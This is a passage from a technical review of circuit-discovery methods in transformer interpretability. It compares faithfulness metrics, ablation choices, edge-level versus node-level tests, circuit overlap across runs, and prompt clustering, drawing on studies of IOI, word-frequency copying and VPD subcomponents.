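Even for a fixed circuit, the score depends on how researchers run the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- the size of the units
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- what to insert in place of the original value (zero, a mean, noise or a value from another prompt)
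- whether to do this at every token position or only at some
- whether to corrupt parts of a clean run or restore parts of a corrupt run
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Some of these choices change what a circuit has to do. Replacing values with means or corrupt values removes only the information that varies between prompts. Replacing them with zeros removes everything, so the circuit may also need to include parts that do general work, such as processing ordinary grammar. Restoring clean values inside the circuit lets the clean signal leak out through edges that don't belong to it, while corrupting everything outside the circuit confines the signal to the circuit.

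The IOI circuit's score of 87% came from a test that kept whole heads, although the circuit includes specific connections between them. When Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways, they got scores above 100% and below 0%. A score above 100% is possible because some heads, such as the negative name-movers, make the right answer less likely. A score below 0% means the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

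A fair comparison between levels would use the same model, prompts, corrupt prompts, replacement values and output measure. It would also treat the MLP blocks the same way, since Wang and colleagues left them running while Ahmad and colleagues masked them. Ideally, it would convert both circuits to a common unit, such as a direction paired with a reader, and test them at several sizes against random selections.

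The MIB benchmark standardizes many of these conditions. Mueller and colleagues supply a corrupted version of every prompt and keep a private test set whose IOI names and objects don't appear in the public data. But MIB's circuit track covers only whole components and the edges between them. Arora and colleagues tested RelP on this track with Llama 3.1 and found that it works well for edges, but they note that the setting is coarser than in their work on neurons.

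MIB's other track does compare small units. Each method identifies directions in a hidden vector that might hold a given variable, and the track tests them by swapping their values between prompts. DAS did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the vector's ordinary coordinates. However, DAS has the advantage of being trained on such swaps, and its directions can also affect the output through paths the model doesn't normally use.

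### Keeping nodes or keeping edges

In the two-component model from earlier, whether the side-by-side circuit passes depends on the level of the test. This circuit wrongly omits the edge from A to B. An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges, so the circuit fails. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected outgoing edge. The embedding, A and B all meet that condition, so the test restores A→B and the circuit gets a perfect score.

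The 85-point difference that Bayat Makou and colleagues found between these tests comes from a deliberately incomplete circuit, containing only the edges that ACDC had selected in all five of their experimental conditions. Across five Pythia models, this partial circuit scored 12–62% accuracy in the edge-level test and 51–99% in the source-level test. The gap was 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Complete circuits left less room for a gap, since those in the largest model already reached 88% in the edge-level test. The result shows how thoroughly a source-level test can hide missing edges, but 85 points isn't a typical error for a published circuit.

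Methods that select units but not connections, such as those that find neuron circuits or mask singular directions, normally get source-level scores because a kept unit's output can reach every later component. These scores are not comparable with edge-level scores for ACDC or Edge Pruning.

### Different circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether models use different circuits to copy rare and common words. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target. Four conditions each drew their words from a different frequency band, and a fifth, the control, mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on five models with three independent sets of prompts per condition, which produced 75 circuits.

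The circuits seemed specialised. In the four larger models, rare words had larger circuits than common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, circuits for the rarest band used 3.2% of the edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common band. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The average Jaccard index in Pythia-1.4B was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so most of the variation was present even within a band.

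To see whether the differences mattered, they added the edges from one band's circuit to the shared core. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 points on the band the edges came from and by 73 points on the other bands. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one point.

The added edges are probably all of a circuit's edges outside the core, although the paper describes them as those found in only one condition. In every model, the gain from adding them equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, and in a separate analysis, edges unique to one condition contributed almost nothing. The figures still show that circuits from one band usually work on the others.

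In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words, a gap that the averages don't show. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. When they repeated the experiment with subject-verb agreement, circuits again worked across bands, but rare words didn't consistently have larger circuits. The asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

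They also replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the swap worked best in the last few layers, where the model may already have found the target word. A swap there would transfer that word however the model had found it.

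#### A test with two known mechanisms

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The cue at the start of each prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not memory, and ablating the MLP blocks there did the reverse. So the two rules depended on different components. The circuits reflected this:

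| | Two circuits for the same rule | Circuits for different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy when tested on the other circuit's prompts | almost 100% | 58% |

The only choices in the accuracy test were the answers from the two rules, so guessing would score 50%. The method can clearly detect a large difference between mechanisms, but two ways of copying a word might differ much less than copying and memory do.

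Bayat Makou and colleagues also caution that they didn't look at features inside components, and that ACDC kept or removed each edge for all token positions at once. The same edge could carry different signals for two frequency bands. ACC++ found something like this in IOI, where name-mover head 9.9 receives different signals depending on the order of the names.

Repeating the search helps separate stable edges from accidental ones. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuits. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to attribution as part of an improved edge selection method that did well on MIB.

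The discovery method still matters. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits the same size as ACDC's reached only 2–15% accuracy on copying, compared with 88–96% for ACDC. EAP-IG's good averages on MIB therefore don't carry over to circuits this small.

### Testing whether the excluded parts are unneeded

A circuit can work on new prompts and still leave out much of the computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows this in the four-layer model that VPD had split into rank-1 subcomponents. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new masks to find which subcomponents were needed for this prediction.

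With one mask, the model only had to predict "her" with the excluded subcomponents switched off, which gave a graph of 6 subcomponents. With the other, it also had to predict "her" when random or adversarial choices switched excluded subcomponents partly or fully back on, which gave a graph of 150 subcomponents. The table shows the probability of "her" in each test.

| Setting of the excluded subcomponents | Graph of 6 | Graph of 150 |
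|---|---|---|
| off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small graph is easy to read. Four subcomponents carry the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost", and two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. These are nearly the same as the most important subcomponents in the large graph, so the small graph reflects something real in the model. It lacks the parts that suppress other predictions. But with the excluded subcomponents off, there is little left of those predictions to suppress, and "her" becomes more likely than in the full model.

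Adversarial training accounts for only part of the difference in size. The size penalty was about 11 times as heavy for the small graph as for the large one, which would have made the small graph smaller anyway. A second example, in which the model had to close an angle bracket after the letters "u, v", is better controlled because the penalties differed only by a factor of two. The ordinary mask kept 14 subcomponents there, and the adversarially trained one kept 158.

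In the VPD team's bracket example, ablating the large graph's attention outputs in the full model's second layer at the last token lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. The same ablation in the graph left the probability at about 1 when the excluded subcomponents were off, but lowered it to 0.021 when they were set adversarially. So the ordinary test, with those subcomponents off, missed a part that the full model needs.

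#### What this means for other learned masks

Edge Pruning also tests its masks in only one setting, with all excluded edges corrupted at once. *Beyond Components* does much the same for OV and MLP directions. A low KL divergence therefore doesn't show that each excluded edge or direction is unnecessary.

One could test such a circuit by restoring subsets of the excluded edges, chosen at random or by an adversary, to their clean values and checking whether the output stays close to the model's. So far the VPD team has run such tests only on VPD's subcomponents, though the 26-head IOI circuit failed a similar test.

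Robustness also determines whether explanations can be combined. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains "The princess lost her crown" and another explains "The prince lost his crown". If the parts excluded from each set are unneeded, the two sets together should still give the right pronoun for both sentences. Otherwise, adding the prince's subcomponents could stop the princess's set from producing "her".

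However, an unrestricted adversary may be too strict a test, because it can make the small amounts of noise from unused subcomponents add up. VPD normally limits this by making the adversary use the same settings for a whole batch of texts, but that doesn't help when the test uses a single prompt, as in the princess example. Some of the drop from 0.895 to below 0.0005 may therefore come from noise tuned to that prompt. The bracket example doesn't depend on such noise, because ablating the attention outputs damaged the full model too.

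### Does a task have only one circuit?

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that searches for "the" circuit of a task wrongly assume there is only one. They used DiscoGP to find a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, then ran DiscoGP again with a penalty on the edges already found. They set excluded edges to zero and call a circuit that still works a "sheaf".

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either circuit. This is about twice the 46 that two random selections of these sizes would share. Across nine tasks, pairs of circuits found this way overlapped by 4–11%.

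The two circuits may not be independent mechanisms. If each were complete and worked alongside the other, the model should still do the task after losing one. But with the first circuit removed, the model chooses the right name only 46% of the time, even though it keeps 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit.

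#### The edges that the circuits share

Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times, and only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. They take this as evidence against a common core, but 20 random selections would almost never share even one edge, and a core of 11 edges scored over 90% by itself.

A further search reduced the 11 edges to three, which still gave the right name 86.7% of the time. They run from the embedding to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. This is surprising because head 10.7 is one of the negative name-movers.

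The three-edge circuit probably uses a shortcut. It has no edges into the head's query or key, so the head must attend equally to every position. If the head still lowers the logits of the names it reads, it lowers "John" about twice as much as "Mary", because "John" appears twice. That is enough to rank "Mary" above "John", but the full model controls the head's attention differently. A circuit can therefore be small and accurate because zero ablation has changed what a component does.

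Without these three edges, DiscoGP could no longer find good circuits for IOI as a whole, and average accuracy was 52%. It did find good circuits when Chen and colleagues separated the two name orders, and they conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But separating the orders makes the task much easier, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can choose the first name and ignore which one repeats.

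#### Stricter requirements make circuits more alike

Chen and colleagues also repeated ACDC with the heads of each layer in different orders, and Edge Pruning with different random starts. The last column gives the share of all selected edges that appeared in every run.

| Method on IOI | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, corrupt values | 353 | 174 | 608 | 29% |
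| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| Edge Pruning, matching the whole output | 499 | 226 | 787 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning, rewarding only the right answer | 320 | 35 | 644 | 5% |

The circuits agreed much more when they had to match the model's whole output distribution, or when excluded edges took ordinary values from another prompt. Many of the alternative circuits therefore depend on a lenient objective or an unnatural ablation. But even with the stricter settings, fewer than a third of the edges appeared in every run, so one run is not enough to identify the circuit.

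Chen and colleagues also prove that alternative circuits should exist under certain assumptions. If each edge adds a roughly independent amount to the output, many different sets of edges will add up to nearly the same total. For example, six edges that contribute 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 units can reach 7 as 1 + 6, 2 + 5 or 3 + 4. When the right answer leads by a clear margin, small differences between the totals don't change the model's answer. This explains why a search can return many circuits, but it doesn't show that each set is a separate mechanism, since the intact model uses all six edges together.

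### Can one circuit contain several mechanisms?

The opposite mistake is to assume that one faithful circuit describes one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption by mixing addition with entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges.

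| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both tasks. About 28% of its edges appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher could not tell from the mixed circuit's faithfulness scores that it combines two mechanisms.

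Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit from one variant did worse on the other variant than the other variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

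All the circuits had the same share of edges, so size can't explain these failures, though it might for rare and common words. But a one-way failure doesn't prove that the mechanisms are different, because one variant may use everything the other uses and a little more. The 7 pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, and they came only from IOI and entity binding.

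#### Grouping prompts before the search

To avoid mixing mechanisms, Rai and colleagues add a step to the usual workflow.

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt, and record the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
2. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt, and use a standard clustering method to group similar prompts.
3. Find a circuit for each group with an existing method.

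When prompts from different tasks were mixed, the method sorted them into groups that each contained only one task. It also separated the variants well in most of the 7 pairs that had failed to transfer both ways. In four of these, the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups showed this pattern in two of the 7.

For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also gave the method the number of groups to form within each task, which a researcher wouldn't normally know. They therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test, not as a list of the model's mechanisms.

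### What each level detects and misses

The table covers the units in this comparison, with a test that could reveal each one's main blind spot.

| Unit | What it detects | What it misses | Test that exposes the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and MLP blocks | Which components a behaviour depends on | Several jobs in one head, and heads that can replace each other | Patch one signal at a time, and ablate heads in groups |
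| Edges between components | Which later component uses an earlier one's output | What the edge carries, and other routes that work equally well | Split the signal into directions, repeat the search, and test circuits on each other's prompts |
| Neurons | Specific units inside MLP blocks | Jobs spread over interchangeable neurons | Ablate the active neurons and switch on others that write the same signal |
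| Learned features | Signals that share neurons | Whatever the autoencoder or transcoder fails to reconstruct | Remove the error nodes and measure the loss in performance |
| Singular directions | Separate pieces of what one head reads or writes | Jobs whose directions aren't at right angles, and jobs shared by several heads | Compare SVD with other rank-1 splits of the same matrices |
| Edges labelled with singular directions | The signals that make a head attend to a token | What the head copies, and what happens inside MLP blocks | Patch the head's value input and the inputs of the MLP blocks |
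| Parameter subcomponents | Jobs that cross the boundaries between heads | Second copies of a mechanism, and distinctions absent from the training text | Ablate the subcomponents and check whether the behaviour survives, then repeat the decomposition on other text |
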